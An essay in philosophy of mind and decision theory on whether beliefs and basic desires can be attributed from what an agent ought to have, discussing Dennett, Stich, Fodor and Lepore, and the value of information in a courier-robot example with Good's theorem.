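# Attributing beliefs and basic desires by what an agent ought to have

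## Beliefs, basic desires and the question of how to attribute them

To attribute a belief or desire to someone is to say that they have it. People often do this with friends, strangers, animals and machines, and they rarely examine what is going on inside them first. Philosophers of mind and decision theorists have asked what justifies the practice. One answer is that we work out what an agent ought to believe and want in its situation, then suppose that it does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett built a theory of mind on this answer, and he repeatedly used a chess-playing computer as an example.

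Suppose a player's bishop attacks the computer's rook. The player has never read the program, but she knows that its makers built it to win and that it keeps a record of where every piece stands. She concludes that it believes its rook is in danger, and she expects it to respond. In a subtler case from Dennett (1981), *True Believers*, the computer leaves the player's knight alone because it knows that taking the knight would lead to the loss of its rook some moves later. Dennett (1971) pointed out in *Intentional Systems* that the player will make the same prediction whether she speaks of the machine's beliefs and desires or, as some readers will prefer, of its stored information and goals.

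The player worked out what the computer believes about the rook, but she assumed from the start that it wants to win. Nothing on the board justifies that assumption. In one variant of chess, each side tries to get rid of its own pieces, and a computer built for that variant could face exactly the same position. It ought to have the same belief, since the bishop attacks the rook in either game, but it would want to lose the rook. The player knows which computer she is facing only because somebody told her or because she has watched it play. She inferred the belief from what the computer ought to believe, but it is not obvious that she could have inferred the desire from any "ought".

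### Belief, desire and expected utility

A belief is a state that represents the world as being a certain way, and it is mistaken if the world is not that way. To represent something is to be about it. Beliefs can be about icebergs, for example, though icebergs themselves are not about anything (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987, *Intentionality*). Beliefs also come in degrees, called credences, which are written as probabilities between 0 and 1. Someone who thinks rain is a little more likely than not might have a credence of 0.6 in rain.

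Desire is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) starts with the example of Nora, who wants tea. She will typically make some, finds the thought of tea pleasant and its absence unpleasant, keeps thinking about it, and sees it as a good idea. Philosophers disagree about which of these effects makes her state a desire. According to the most common theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. The philosopher Dennis Stampe raised a problem for this theory with the case of a nervous tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault. That belief may cause him to serve that way, even though he does not want to double-fault. Rival theories define desire by pleasure, the appearance of goodness, the direction of attention, or the role of a state in learning from reward. Someone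 who only wants to know what Nora wants can usually leave the dispute open, because these effects mostly occur together.

Decision theory puts numbers on both attitudes. A utility function is a numerical measure of how strongly an agent desires each outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by how probable the outcome is if the agent performs the act:

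EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

Here A is the act, the sum runs over every possible outcome o, P_A(o) is the probability of o on the supposition that the agent does A, and U(o) is the utility of o. The theory recommends the act with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker with a credence of 0.6 in rain who is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Staying dry but carrying an umbrella is worth 5 to the walker, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it yields (0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 10) = 4, so the walker should take it.

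The sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. If the three outcomes are worth 4, 2 and 8 instead, the walker still ranks them the same way, but taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4, so the walker does better to leave it. This is because staying dry with an umbrella is now only a third of the way from the worst outcome to the best, instead of halfway.

The formula leaves open where the utilities should come from. Most decision theorists today take them to represent the agent's preferences, which can be for anything, including (in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example) dying in place of one's child. The economist and philosopher John Broome instead takes them to represent which outcomes are objectively better. On his reading, a person's preferences could fail to meet a standard, but that standard comes from a view about goodness that the calculation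 does not require.

### Direction of fit

Philosophers often distinguish belief from desire by saying that the two have opposite directions of fit. A belief should fit the world, whereas a desire is satisfied only if the world fits it. Lauria (2017), in *The "Guise of the Ought-to-Be"*, illustrates this with a man called Sam. If Sam believes that it is sunny in London when it is raining, he has made a mistake and should change his belief. If he wants it to be sunny when it is raining, his desire is unsatisfied, but he has made no mistake, and the rain alone gives him no reason to stop wanting sun. The fox in La Fontaine's fable, who stops wanting the grapes because he cannot reach them, treats a desire as if it were a belief.

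Lauria turns the metaphor into a test that compares when a state is satisfied with when it is correct. A belief is satisfied and correct under the same condition, which is that it is true. The two conditions can differ for a desire, since a virtuous Juliet may want the right thing and never get it, while a vicious Romeo may get exactly what he should not have wanted. The test is compatible with criticizing Romeo's desire, but checking whether the desire was satisfied does not reveal what is wrong with it.

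Some philosophers would narrow the gap between beliefs and desires by holding that to desire something is simply to believe that it is good, so that desires can also be true or false. David Lewis argued against one version of this idea, that a rational person is moved to bring something about to the extent that she believes it is good. He showed that this thesis leads to inconsistencies within a standard form of decision theory, because rational agents revise their beliefs and their desires in different ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, others have replied with reformulations that they think escape this result. Even if one of these works, an interpreter using it would first have to know which things are good, and that is much harder to establish than whether it is raining.

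### Basic and instrumental desires

Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, describes a man called Brown who is going to spend his holiday in the Nevada desert, although he dislikes hot weather. He wants to go because a certain species of spider lives only in the desert, and he wants a specimen to add to his collection. The collection has no economic value, and Brown does not even find spiders pretty. He wants the collection because it is his hobby, and he has no further reason.

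Brown's desire to go to Nevada is instrumental, meaning he has it because he believes going will help satisfy another desire. If he learned that the same spider lived in some cool woods near his home, he would stop wanting to go. His desire to collect spiders is basic, meaning he holds it for its own sake. No discovery about where spiders live would remove it. For people in general, Dennett lists survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment as the desires that normally end the "why?" questions. Someone who says she moved her chair to be more comfortable does not have to explain why she wants comfort.

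A person can want the same thing both for itself and as a means to something else, as a hungry person with a long drive ahead wants lunch. The outcomes in a decision problem also don't always correspond to basic desires. The umbrella example treats being dry as an outcome, and therefore as something the walker wants for itself, but most people want to be dry because being wet is uncomfortable. Whoever sets up the problem stops tracing desires back to more basic ones where it is convenient.

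The distinction matters because instrumental desires are comparatively easy to attribute. Given Brown's passion for spiders and his beliefs about where they live, anyone could work out that he has a reason to visit Nevada. The difficulty is all in attributing that passion and those beliefs to him.

### Normative, projective and empirical attribution

In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore take from Dennett a contrast between a normative and a projective principle of interpretation, and defend a third approach against both. The example of a single chess opponent can illustrate all three.

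In normative attribution, we ascribe an attitude to an agent because the agent ought to have it in its circumstances. For example, my chess opponent can see the board and knows the rules, so she ought to believe that my bishop attacks her rook. I therefore conclude that she does.

In projective attribution, we ascribe to an agent the attitudes we suppose we would have in her place. For example, after four hours of chess I would probably have overlooked a bishop in the far corner, so I suppose that a player who has been playing that long has overlooked it too.

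In empirical attribution, we ascribe an attitude to an agent because our observations of the agent support it. Fodor and Lepore mention a chess player who reliably falls for knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. If I have seen my opponent repeatedly fall for forks, I can predict that she will not notice the next one. I can do this without a view about what she ought to notice, and without knowing what is wrong with how she plans her moves.

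The methods can disagree. In another of Stich's examples, a boy at a lemonade stand gives two cents too little in change. If we insisted that he has the beliefs he ought to have about quarters and subtraction, we would have to conclude that he means to cheat. Our first thought is instead that he is not yet very good at sums, partly because we can remember being bad at them ourselves. Stich's point is that when we imagine ourselves in another person's position, we imagine ourselves as fallible.

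Normative attribution therefore needs a further premise, because my opponent may not see a threat that she ought to see. This bridging premise is that agents of her kind mostly have the attitudes they ought to have. For the computer, Dennett divides it into the assumptions that the machine will work as designed and that the design is good. Either may be false, and a player usually finds out by losing to the machine or beating it. Fodor and Lepore think that for any creature, whether its beliefs are mostly true is likewise a question of fact about that creature. Their opponents hold that nothing would count as a believer unless it got most things right.

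### Five senses of "ought"

"Ought" is ambiguous, and an argument about desires can easily begin with one sense and end with another. An example from Stich helps to keep the senses apart. Smith knows that he has a dreadful allergy to chocolate. One taste gives him painful hives for a week. At the checkout he stares at a chocolate bar for a minute, buys it and gobbles it down.

The evidential "ought" concerns what a person's evidence supports. Smith has had hives before, so he ought to believe that this bar will cause them. Papineau (1999) understands the main norms of judgement as directions for reaching the truth, which would make the evidential "ought" a kind of advice for anyone seeking truth. Gabor (2024), in *Deontic Intentionality*, defends a stricter rule, that one ought to believe something if and only if it is so. The two norms conflict when the evidence is misleading. If the factory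 had put a harmless carob bar in a chocolate wrapper, Smith's evidence would support the false belief that it would make him ill. An interpreter who wants to know what Smith believes should go by his evidence.

The instrumental "ought" concerns means to ends a person already has. If Smith wants above all to avoid hives, he ought to leave the bar on the shelf. Without that desire, this "ought" would no longer apply to him.

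In the biological or design-based sense, a thing ought to perform its function, as an alarm clock ought to ring at the hour its owner set. Bodies need energy, and an appetite for sweet, fatty food helps to supply it. By that standard, there may be nothing wrong with Smith's craving, even though it will soon make him miserable for a week.

The prudential "ought" concerns what is good for the person. By this standard Smith ought not to want the bar, even if he no longer cares what happens to his skin. Fodor and Lepore discuss a prudential principle, that agents mostly desire what it would be good for them to have.

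The moral "ought" takes everyone else into account. If the bar belonged to the child ahead of him in the queue, Smith morally ought to want the child to keep it, whether or not eating it would cause hives.

Smith's desire for chocolate can be biologically appropriate but imprudent, and it is morally objectionable only if the chocolate belongs to someone else. We therefore can't follow the instruction to attribute to Smith "the desires he ought to have" until we know which kind of "ought" is meant.

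### The suspected asymmetry

Beliefs raise much less of this trouble. Once we know an agent's goal and what it has been able to observe, the evidential "ought" usually settles what it should believe about matters that bear on that goal. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, writes, "Beliefs answer to what is true, goals to what is good." Levine gives the example of a delivery drone. If its map labels a highway as the customer's address, it will put the pizza down in traffic, and anyone can find the error by comparing the map with the ground. The same drone could carry a bomb, and comparing the map with the ground would not show that it ought to carry a pizza instead.

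Stich says that our grasp of rational desire is "rather more tenuous" than our grasp of rational belief, but he thinks we have some grasp of it. He calls Smith's desire for the chocolate simply irrational, and says the same of Jones, a successful writer with good health and many friends who wants to die. "Irrational" seems to him much too strong a word for Brown, but he also finds it implausible that Brown *ought* to want the spider.

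Brown is the harder case for attribution. Normative attribution works when an agent is required to believe or want something, because the interpreter then has something definite to ascribe. The fact that a desire is merely permissible gives no reason to think that any particular person has it. It is permissible for Brown to want to collect spiders, or stamps, or nothing. By contrast, the evidence on a chessboard settles whether a competent player ought to believe that her rook is safe.

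Reason may require everyone to have some basic desires, though David Hume's followers deny this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that there may be no good that rationality requires us to seek. A creature's needs or a machine's design might instead determine which basic desires it ought to have. Dennett uses the same rule for beliefs and desires, attributing to a system those it ought to have. His list of desires, which includes survival, food and comfort, is a reasonable guess about a stranger, but it would not lead anyone to Brown's spiders.

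## Dennett's rule for attributing beliefs and desires

Dennett's rule is part of a method of prediction that he calls the intentional stance. "Intentional" is used here in a technical sense. It describes states that are about something, as beliefs and desires are, and doesn't mean "deliberate." In *True Believers*, Dennett explains the method by comparing it with two simpler ones.

### Three ways of predicting what a thing will do

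Someone who adopts the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its physical makeup and the laws of nature. A cook does this when she predicts what will happen if she leaves a pot on the burner too long. The method should in principle work for anything, but using it on a chess computer would mean tracing the effects of every electrical signal through the machine until it printed a move.

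In the design stance, we predict what a thing will do by assuming that it will do what its designers meant it to do, without working through the physics. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its face, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The prediction fails if the clock is broken or has been pumped full of liquid helium, and then we have to predict its behavior from physics instead.

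When something is too complicated to predict even from its design, we can adopt the intentional stance. We first decide to treat it as a rational agent. Then we work out what beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. Finally, we predict that it will do whatever would further its goals if its beliefs were true.

Suppose a mouse can see a cat at a mousehole on its left and some cheese at another on its right. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett points out that we know the mouse will go right, even if we have never read about experiments with mice in mazes. We know this because the mouse can see both holes, so it ought to believe that the cat is on the left and the cheese is on the right. It also ought to want to eat and to stay out of danger.

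Dennett thinks that anything whose behavior this strategy predicts reliably and in many cases really is a believer. Whether the predictions come true is an objective fact, but he thinks nobody could identify the beliefs without adopting the strategy. He thinks it works widely, even for lightning, which an electrician once told him always wants to find the best way to ground but can be tricked into taking the second-best. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1993) is stricter. If a sea creature waves its tentacles whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water, then a simple trigger explains everything it does, and we gain nothing by adding that it wants food. Attributing the desire helps explain behavior when an animal gets food in many ways that have nothing else in common.

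### The rule for beliefs

The fundamental rule is to attribute the beliefs that the system ought to have. This is too general to be much use, so Dennett derives a more specific rule from it, which is to attribute all the truths relevant to the system's interests that its experience has made available.

The beliefs we attribute to people depend largely on what information is available to them. People normally learn about the things around them, so if someone watched a gun being loaded, we are slow to believe that he didn't know it was loaded. But people don't learn everything they could. Dennett says he doesn't usually know the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers in a room he is in, although he could easily work it out if it interested him. He has no use for the information, so he doesn't form the belief.

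An interpreter who followed this rule strictly would attribute too much, since people forget even important things. She would also never attribute a false belief. Dennett answers that a false belief needs a special explanation, which will consist mostly of true beliefs. A man who falsely believes that there is a snake on the barstool may truly believe that he seems to see one, that he is in a bar, and that the stool is less than a yard away. Something went wrong at one point, perhaps because he hallucinated, and the rest followed sensibly. We hesitate to attribute a false belief when we can't explain it in this way. A man in a bar once telephoned a biologist Dennett knew to settle a bet about whether rabbits were birds. When he was told they were not, he said "Damn!" and hung up. Dennett thinks we would need to hear more before accepting that the man had really believed rabbits were birds.

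People also have sophisticated beliefs that do not come directly from anything they have seen or heard. To attribute these, we have to trace them back to more ordinary beliefs through mostly good reasoning. Dennett doubts that a person's beliefs can be counted, but guesses that if they could, fewer than a tenth would fall outside the rule about relevant and available truths.

### The rule for desires

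The rule about beliefs mentions the system's interests, so an interpreter needs to know what these are before she can use it. Dennett proposes attributing the desires that the system ought to have. For people, this gives his list of basic desires, from survival to entertainment. He then derives two rules for attributing other desires, one for whatever the system believes is good for it and one for whatever it believes is the best means to its other ends.

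Dennett's list of basic desires differs between his papers. Stich quotes *Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology* (1981), which derives desires from biological needs. On this account, evolved creatures desire survival and procreation, "and hence" food, security, health, sex, wealth, power and influence. Food is an instrumental desire here rather than a basic one, and comfort and entertainment are missing.

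Dennett says that bizarre and harmful desires, like false beliefs, require special stories. But the two kinds of story differ. The story about the snake explains why a man who was in a position to see an empty barstool did not form the belief that anyone in his position ought to have. With Brown, the spider collector, it is hard to say what he ought to have wanted instead. Dennett could count the spiders as entertainment, and that might well be right. However, "entertainment" covers whatever a person happens to enjoy, so we can apply the word to Brown's hobby only after we find out what the hobby is.

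The same difficulty appears in Dennett's own example of a very specific desire, in which a customer asks for a two-egg mushroom omelet, some French bread and butter, and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. Nobody could have attributed that desire to her by thinking about what she ought to want. We know about it because she told us, so the attribution is empirical. Dennett adds that speech can make a desire more definite than it was before, as when a waiter asks someone who has ordered baked beans how many they want.

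Mistakes about desires also lead to mistakes about beliefs. If a burglar and a fire inspector walk through the same house, the burglar ought to notice that the back door has no alarm, and the inspector ought to notice that the smoke detector has no battery. Both visitors can see both facts, so we cannot tell from their experience alone who has noticed what. If we mistake the burglar for the inspector, we will attribute the wrong beliefs to him, even if we apply Dennett's rule for beliefs perfectly.

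In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett accepted that we can infer a creature's beliefs from its behavior only if we assume certain desires, and its desires only if we assume certain beliefs. He thought three things constrain these attributions: the creature's demonstrable needs for survival, the regularities in its behavior, and the assumption that it is well designed. An interpreter has to observe the regularities, so even this early version of the method did not rest entirely on what the creature ought to think and want.

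Adding that agents do what they believe will get them what they want does not help much. Bennett calls this principle "so right that it is analytic", meaning that it is true because of what "believe" and "want" mean. It requires a creature's beliefs and desires to fit together in a certain way, but it doesn't determine which ones the creature has.

### The method as an argument

Written out as an argument, the method looks like this:

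1. This agent ought to have attitude A in its circumstances.
2. Agents of this kind mostly have the attitudes they ought to have.
3. So this agent probably has attitude A.

The second line is the bridging premise. Without it, we could conclude at most that the agent is at fault if it lacks A.

The bridging premise, that an agent mostly has the attitudes it ought to have, must hold for the type of attitude we want to attribute. Suppose 98 out of every 100 of a child's beliefs are the ones he ought to have, but he gets a third of his sums wrong. The premise is true of his beliefs as a whole, but it would be a mistake to rely on it when he is counting out change. Similarly, someone could show that people are nearly always right about what is in front of them without showing whether they want what they ought to want.

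Dennett defends the bridging premise partly by appeal to natural selection and partly by arguing that prediction would be impossible without it. He also hints at a defense that would need no evidence. In a passage that Fodor and Lepore quote, he says that "a false belief system is a conceptual impossibility". On this view, if most of a creature's supposed beliefs were false, they would not count as beliefs.

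Fodor and Lepore reply by inventing "shmeliefs", which are exactly like beliefs except that their definition doesn't require most of them to be true. They guide action in the same way and are true or false under the same conditions. If Dennett were right about the word "belief", and most of what we think turned out to be false, we would have discovered that we have shmeliefs rather than beliefs. Nothing else would change. My chess opponent would still have either noticed my bishop or not, and I would still have to find out how reliable she is. I think this reply succeeds against the definitional defense, because how we define "belief" has no effect on how observant an opponent is.

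### Normative and projective principles

In *Mid-Term Examination*, the essay that closes his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*, Dennett describes normative and projective principles as the two main rivals in the theory of interpretation. He puts himself on the normative side, along with David Lewis. Fodor and Lepore find four separate principles on that side:

- The truth principle: an interpretation must represent a creature's beliefs as mostly true, by the interpreter's lights.
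- The coherence principle: an interpretation must represent those beliefs as mostly coherent, again by the interpreter's lights.
- The closure principle: if an interpretation represents a creature as believing something, it must also represent the creature as believing everything that follows from it.
- The probity principle: creatures with beliefs and desires "mostly desire what it would be good for them to have".

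All four principles are meant to hold necessarily, so that nothing could violate them and still have a mind. But some are much stronger than others. Most people's beliefs are probably coherent enough to satisfy the coherence principle, but the closure principle implies that anyone who believes the axioms of arithmetic also believes every theorem that follows from them, including those nobody has proved.

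Probity is the only one of the four principles that concerns desires. Fodor and Lepore note that Dennett explicitly endorses it and that his argument for the truth principle would support it equally well, but they spend nearly all their effort on truth and closure. To apply probity, an interpreter must know what is good for the creature, a difficulty the other principles don't raise. She can usually tell whether the creature's beliefs about its surroundings are true by looking around her. Probity is also narrower than Dennett's own rule, because it covers only what would be good for someone to have, and there may be other things he ought to want. For example, a father may give his daughter a kidney because he wants her to live, even if the operation leaves him worse off.

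Fodor and Lepore also reject the projective approach, at least as an account of what it means to have a belief. On that account, when Smith says that John believes it is raining, he means that John is in the state that would normally cause Smith to say "it's raining". Fodor and Lepore imagine a three-year-old who hears his father talking about the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths. The child might well think that his father has beliefs about this that the child could not express. That seems to be true, but on the projective account it is a contradiction, since there is nothing the child would say if he were in his father's state. They conclude that what one person can believe does not depend on what another person can say.

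The objection is weaker against projection as a way of guessing. A three-year-old can use his own beliefs to guess what other three-year-olds believe, and stop using this method when his father starts talking about philosophy.

### Stich's objection from irrational belief

Dennett tells interpreters to start by assuming perfect rationality and to revise downward where necessary. According to Stich, this starting point makes it impossible to describe some of the most ordinary facts about people. He imagines an astronaut who sends his craft into a dangerous spin. Perhaps the computer was down and he miscalculated the setting by hand, or perhaps he forgot to allow for the gravity of a nearby asteroid he could see through the window. Both explanations make sense, but neither could be true of an ideally rational agent, who would believe everything that follows from his other beliefs.

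Blame can also depend on these failures. In another of Stich's cases, an engineer named Oscar must stop any operation that might cause an explosion. The factory blows up, and an inquiry finds that Oscar's data logically implied an equation that any competent engineer would have recognized as a sign of trouble. Oscar has an excellent defense, because deriving the equation required a theorem that a Cambridge professor proved six months after the accident. Oscar did not believe the equation, and nobody could have expected him to. But an interpreter who followed the closure principle would have to say that he believed it all along.

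Stich finds two responses in Dennett's writings, which he calls the hard line and the soft line. In the hard line, Dennett keeps the ideal and plays down our departures from it. He claims that when a prediction fails, we first look for something the person had not seen or heard, or for a goal we had weighed wrongly, and question the person's rationality only as a last resort. Stich denies that we do this and gives the boy at the lemonade stand as a counterexample.

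Some cases fit Dennett's description better. Otto, a junior employee at the factory, has memorized an instruction to evacuate the building if the red light flashes. The light flashes and he does nothing. He says afterward that he remembered the instruction, saw the light and was paying attention, but that it never occurred to him to order an evacuation. Here we do suspect that he was asleep or had some sinister motive. Stich explains the difference by saying that we can imagine making the boy's mistake ourselves but can't imagine making Otto's. If he is right, we assume that other people are roughly as rational as we are.

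The hard line would also be bad for psychology. When Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird gave people deceptively difficult reasoning problems, many got them wrong. If we had to assume that everyone who answered wrongly had misunderstood the instructions or didn't care about getting it right, psychologists would have no errors of reasoning to study.

The soft line allows for imperfect agents. We could describe a range of agents with particular weaknesses of memory and reasoning, then find out by observation which best predicts what a given person does. Stich much prefers this line, but Dennett has expressed doubts about it, comparing it to adding an "Official Tolerance Rule" to chess, under which a game with up to a set number of illegal moves would count as legal.

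The joke assumes the point in dispute. The rules of chess define what a legal game is, so nobody could discover that legal games contain illegal moves. The rules of logic would play the same role for belief only if a creature had to reason well to count as having beliefs. Stich denies this and holds that a creature can have beliefs and reason badly.

Stich has a more radical doubt about whether we know what beliefs an agent "ought" to have. Ought Descartes to have believed his theory of vortices? Should Nixon have expected to escape impeachment? When a fly passes a frog, ought the frog to believe that there is a fly there, or just some food, or that flicking its tongue will put something tasty in its mouth? These questions cast doubt on the first premise of the argument for beliefs as well as desires. Stich thinks a theory of what creatures ought to want would be "if anything, more problematic".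 His cases of the suicidal writer and the allergic chocolate-eater are meant to show that people often want what they should not.

But I don't think the questions about belief are all equally obscure. It is hard to know what Descartes ought to have believed because we would have to reconstruct everything he had read and seen, and decide how much weight he should have given it. It is easier with a chess player, whose evidence about where the pieces are is all on the board. We may not need to choose between the frog's possible beliefs if all of them would lead it to flick its tongue in the same direction.

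### Dennett's reply

Dennett's *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981) replied to Stich in the same issue of *Philosophical Topics*. Dennett took both lines. He held that people come close enough to the ideal for the strategy to work, and that the rationality it assumes requires less than perfect consistency. In *Back from the Drawing Board* (1993), he objected to readers who took "rationality" to mean "logicality". If evolution has wired a creature up well, the creature will do the rational thing without working anything out.

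This makes the rationality assumption much more plausible but less informative. If agents need not believe everything that follows from their beliefs, an interpreter has to know which consequences they ought to believe. Dennett suggests that they must be rational enough to reach the implications relevant to their situation at the time. Fodor and Lepore consider a similar principle, that an agent will draw a conclusion if he believes it bears on the success of his plans, and find even this far too strong to be realistic. Oscar, for example, had no way of reaching the equation, though few things could have been more relevant to his job. A principle that allowed for Oscar would have to take into account how hard the reasoning was, and we have to study people to learn what they find hard.

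### Predicting behavior without assuming rationality

Dennett might accept all this and still insist that we need some assumption of rationality. He argues in *Intentional Systems* that knowing what a creature believes is useless unless we suppose that it also believes what follows from those beliefs. Otherwise we could not rule out that it will do "something utterly stupid", and we could not predict its behavior at all.

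Fodor and Lepore reply that "no predictive power at all" is an exaggeration. Suppose that people who believe both p and "if p then q" go on to believe q 87 percent of the time. We could then make useful predictions that were right 87 percent of the time. These predictions would rest on a true claim about how rational people are, so we would not need to pretend that anyone was perfectly rational.

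They then argue that some predictions do not require any assumption about rationality. The moon looks larger near the horizon. Psychologists are not sure whether unconscious reasoning is responsible, and if it is, nobody knows whether the reasoning is any good. We can still predict that a stranger will see the moon as larger there tonight. The chess player who always falls for knight forks is predictable in the same way. In both cases we rely on an intentional law, a reliable regularity connecting one mental state to another or to behavior. If we know that one state regularly leads to another, we can predict the second from the first whether or not the step between them is rational.

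Dennett answers the example of the forks in a footnote that Stich quotes. He agrees that we sometimes predict that a player will forget about a knight once the queen has moved, but says such predictions rest on "loose-jointed inductive hypotheses" about human weaknesses. If made rigorous, they would become predictions from the design or physical stance. He later granted that generalizations learned from experience add to our attributions and sometimes correct them, but maintained that these generalizations are "laid over a fundamental generative and normative framework".

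This has some merit. When I predict that my opponent will fall for a fork, I assume that she can see the board, knows how the pieces move, and is trying to win. Her one weakness is useful to me only because she gets so much else right. If I knew only that she was irrational, I could not predict her next move. But I may have learned that she can see the board and knows the rules the same way I learned that she misses forks, by playing against her. Fodor and Lepore say that anyone who thinks these predictions depend on a background of presumed rationality needs to argue for it, and Dennett's footnote does not. His remark about the design stance does not settle the matter either, because a rule such as "she overlooks forks" predicts her behavior well and still describes what she notices and what she doesn't.

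Fodor and Lepore's most useful example is the boy who delivers the newspaper. To predict that tomorrow's paper will arrive, I need to know that the boy intends to deliver it and that people generally do what they intend. I don't need to suppose that he has weighed his options. Fodor and Lepore say we usually infer in the other direction. Because the boy reliably brings the paper, I suppose that there is probably some reasoning on which it makes sense for him to do so. They add that they have never asked about his motives. He may want the money, or to please his parents, or to be out on his bicycle before anyone else is awake. As long as nothing changes, I can predict what he will do without knowing which. But if the newspaper stops paying him, whether he turns up will depend on what he wanted from the job, and I can't learn that from his record of punctual deliveries.

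## Which beliefs a given goal calls for

The designers of a machine can tell us what they built it to do, whereas we may have to guess what a newspaper boy wants from his job. Suppose a company builds a courier robot whose only goal is to deliver a parcel across a river. The robot can take a short route, which succeeds if a bridge is open and fails if it is closed, or a long route, which succeeds with probability 0.6 whether or not the bridge is open. If the robot's credence that the bridge is open is 0.7, it should take the short route, which gives it a 0.7 chance of delivering the parcel.

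Delivering the parcel is a specified goal, meaning that we take it as given before we attribute any beliefs to the robot. With its camera, the robot could find out whether the barrier on the bridge is down, what color the railings are, and how many gulls are sitting on them. Its goal gives it a reason to check the barrier but not to count the gulls. But the robot can't work out from its goal whether the barrier is down, so it needs evidence for that.

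### What information is worth

The value of a piece of information is the amount by which an agent's expected utility would rise if it could learn that information before choosing. If we count a delivery as 1 and a failure as 0, the robot's expected utility is simply its chance of delivering the parcel. Suppose it can check the bridge before it sets off. If the bridge is open, it will take the short route and succeed. If not, it will take the long route and succeed with probability 0.6. Its chance of success before it checks is therefore:

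(0.7 × 1) + (0.3 × 0.6) = 0.88

This is 0.18 higher than its chance without checking. The whole gain comes from the cases when the bridge is closed, because without checking the robot would have taken a route that was bound to fail.

The robot would gain nothing by learning the bridge's color, because it would take the short route whether the bridge was red or green. This assumes that color is no guide to whether the robot can cross. If the robot believed that all the red bridges in the city were drawbridges, and that drawbridges were often up, the color might be worth knowing. So an agent's other beliefs, as well as its goal, affect which questions matter to it.

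Information about the right subject can also be worthless. Suppose the robot cannot see the bridge but has a sensor that is right 80 percent of the time. A reading of "closed" would lower its credence that the bridge is open from 0.7 to about 0.37, and it should then take the long route. Consulting the sensor would raise its chance of success to about 0.79. If the sensor were right only 60 percent of the time, a reading of "closed" would lower its credence to about 0.61. That is still above 0.6, so the robot should take the short route whatever the reading and would gain nothing by consulting the sensor.

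However, two of these poor sensors would be worth consulting together if their errors were independent. If both read "closed", the robot's credence would fall to about 0.51, and it should take the long route. An interpreter who checked the robot's information one item at a time, and removed every item that made no difference by itself, would wrongly remove both readings.

Now suppose the company changes the robot's goal to photographing a red bridge. It has time to visit only one of two bridges. Its credence is 0.5 that the near bridge is red and 0.4 that the far one is, whatever the near one's color. Without further information it should go to the near bridge, with a 0.5 chance of success. If it could first learn the near bridge's color, its chance would rise to 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.7. Learning the color is now worth 0.2. Learning whether the bridge is open is worth nothing, since the robot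 can take its photograph from the bank.

These calculations make the word "relevant" in Dennett's rule for attributing beliefs more precise. Information is relevant to an agent's goal if learning it, alone or with other information, could change what the agent should do.

### Good's theorem

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good published a three-page proof that free information never lowers the expected utility of a rational agent's choice. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was responding to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Suppose we might bet on a horse called Eclipse. We could use the probability that it will win given that the champion jockey is riding it, or the probability given this and many other facts about the race. If a probability is just a logical relation between a statement and some evidence, both are correct. The puzzle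 is why we should then bet according to the one based on more evidence.

Good's answer was that we can expect to do better if we do. In symbols, the theorem is:

Σ P(e) × max EU(A | e) ≥ max EU(A)

The sum runs over every possible result e of an observation, and P(e) is the agent's credence that it will get that result. EU(A | e) is the expected utility of act A once the agent has learned e, and "max" means that the agent picks the act with the highest expected utility. The left side is the expected utility of observing before choosing, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing straight away.

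The proof works because an agent who looks can still do whatever it would have done without looking. If the robot checked the bridge and then took the short route regardless, its chance of success would be 0.7, as before. By picking the best route for each result, it does at least as well in every case and better when the bridge is closed. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare the agent to a government that wants to maximize its citizens' total income. The government can do at least as well by choosing a tax regime for each state as by choosing one for the whole country, because it could choose the same regime everywhere. The gain from looking is zero only if the same act would be best whatever the agent learned.

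Before Good, Frank Ramsey sketched a version of this argument in two manuscript pages in the 1920s, and Torsell shows that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related one about repeated bets in 1931.

Skyrms sets out several conditions for the theorem in *The Value of Knowledge*. The information must be free. If checking the bridge used battery power and so lowered the robot's chance of success by more than 0.18, the robot would do better not to check. Looking must also leave the situation unchanged. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment, but lights it beforehand to make sure it is dry, which uses it up.

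The agent must also be certain that it will use the information well. This means that it will conditionalize, adopting as its new credences the ones it already had on the supposition that e is true, and then choose the best act. A prisoner who expects his captor to make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes has no reason to want to observe anything. The same is true of a compulsive loser who reasons perfectly from the evidence but then always picks the worst option.

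Skyrms adds that the theorem fails in evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act partly by what it would indicate about the world. In Newcomb's problem, you can take an opaque box alone or take it together with $1,000 that you can see. An experimenter has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she predicted that you would take it alone, and her predictions are fairly reliable. Suppose she offers you a free look inside. A follower of evidential decision theory will presumably refuse, because he knows that he would take both the box and the $1,000 whatever he saw, and that would be evidence that the box is empty. The robot has no such reason to avoid looking at the bridge, because nobody opens or closes the bridge based on a prediction of the robot's route.

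Ahmed and Salow describe a subtler exception that involves only ordinary eyesight. An unmarked clock has a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. Someone who glances at it can judge the direction only to within one place. If the hand points to 53, she learns that it points to 52, 53 or 54. Two of those three numbers are even, so she ends up with a credence of about 0.67 that the number is even, when it is actually odd. If the number is even, she will likewise be misled into thinking it is probably odd.

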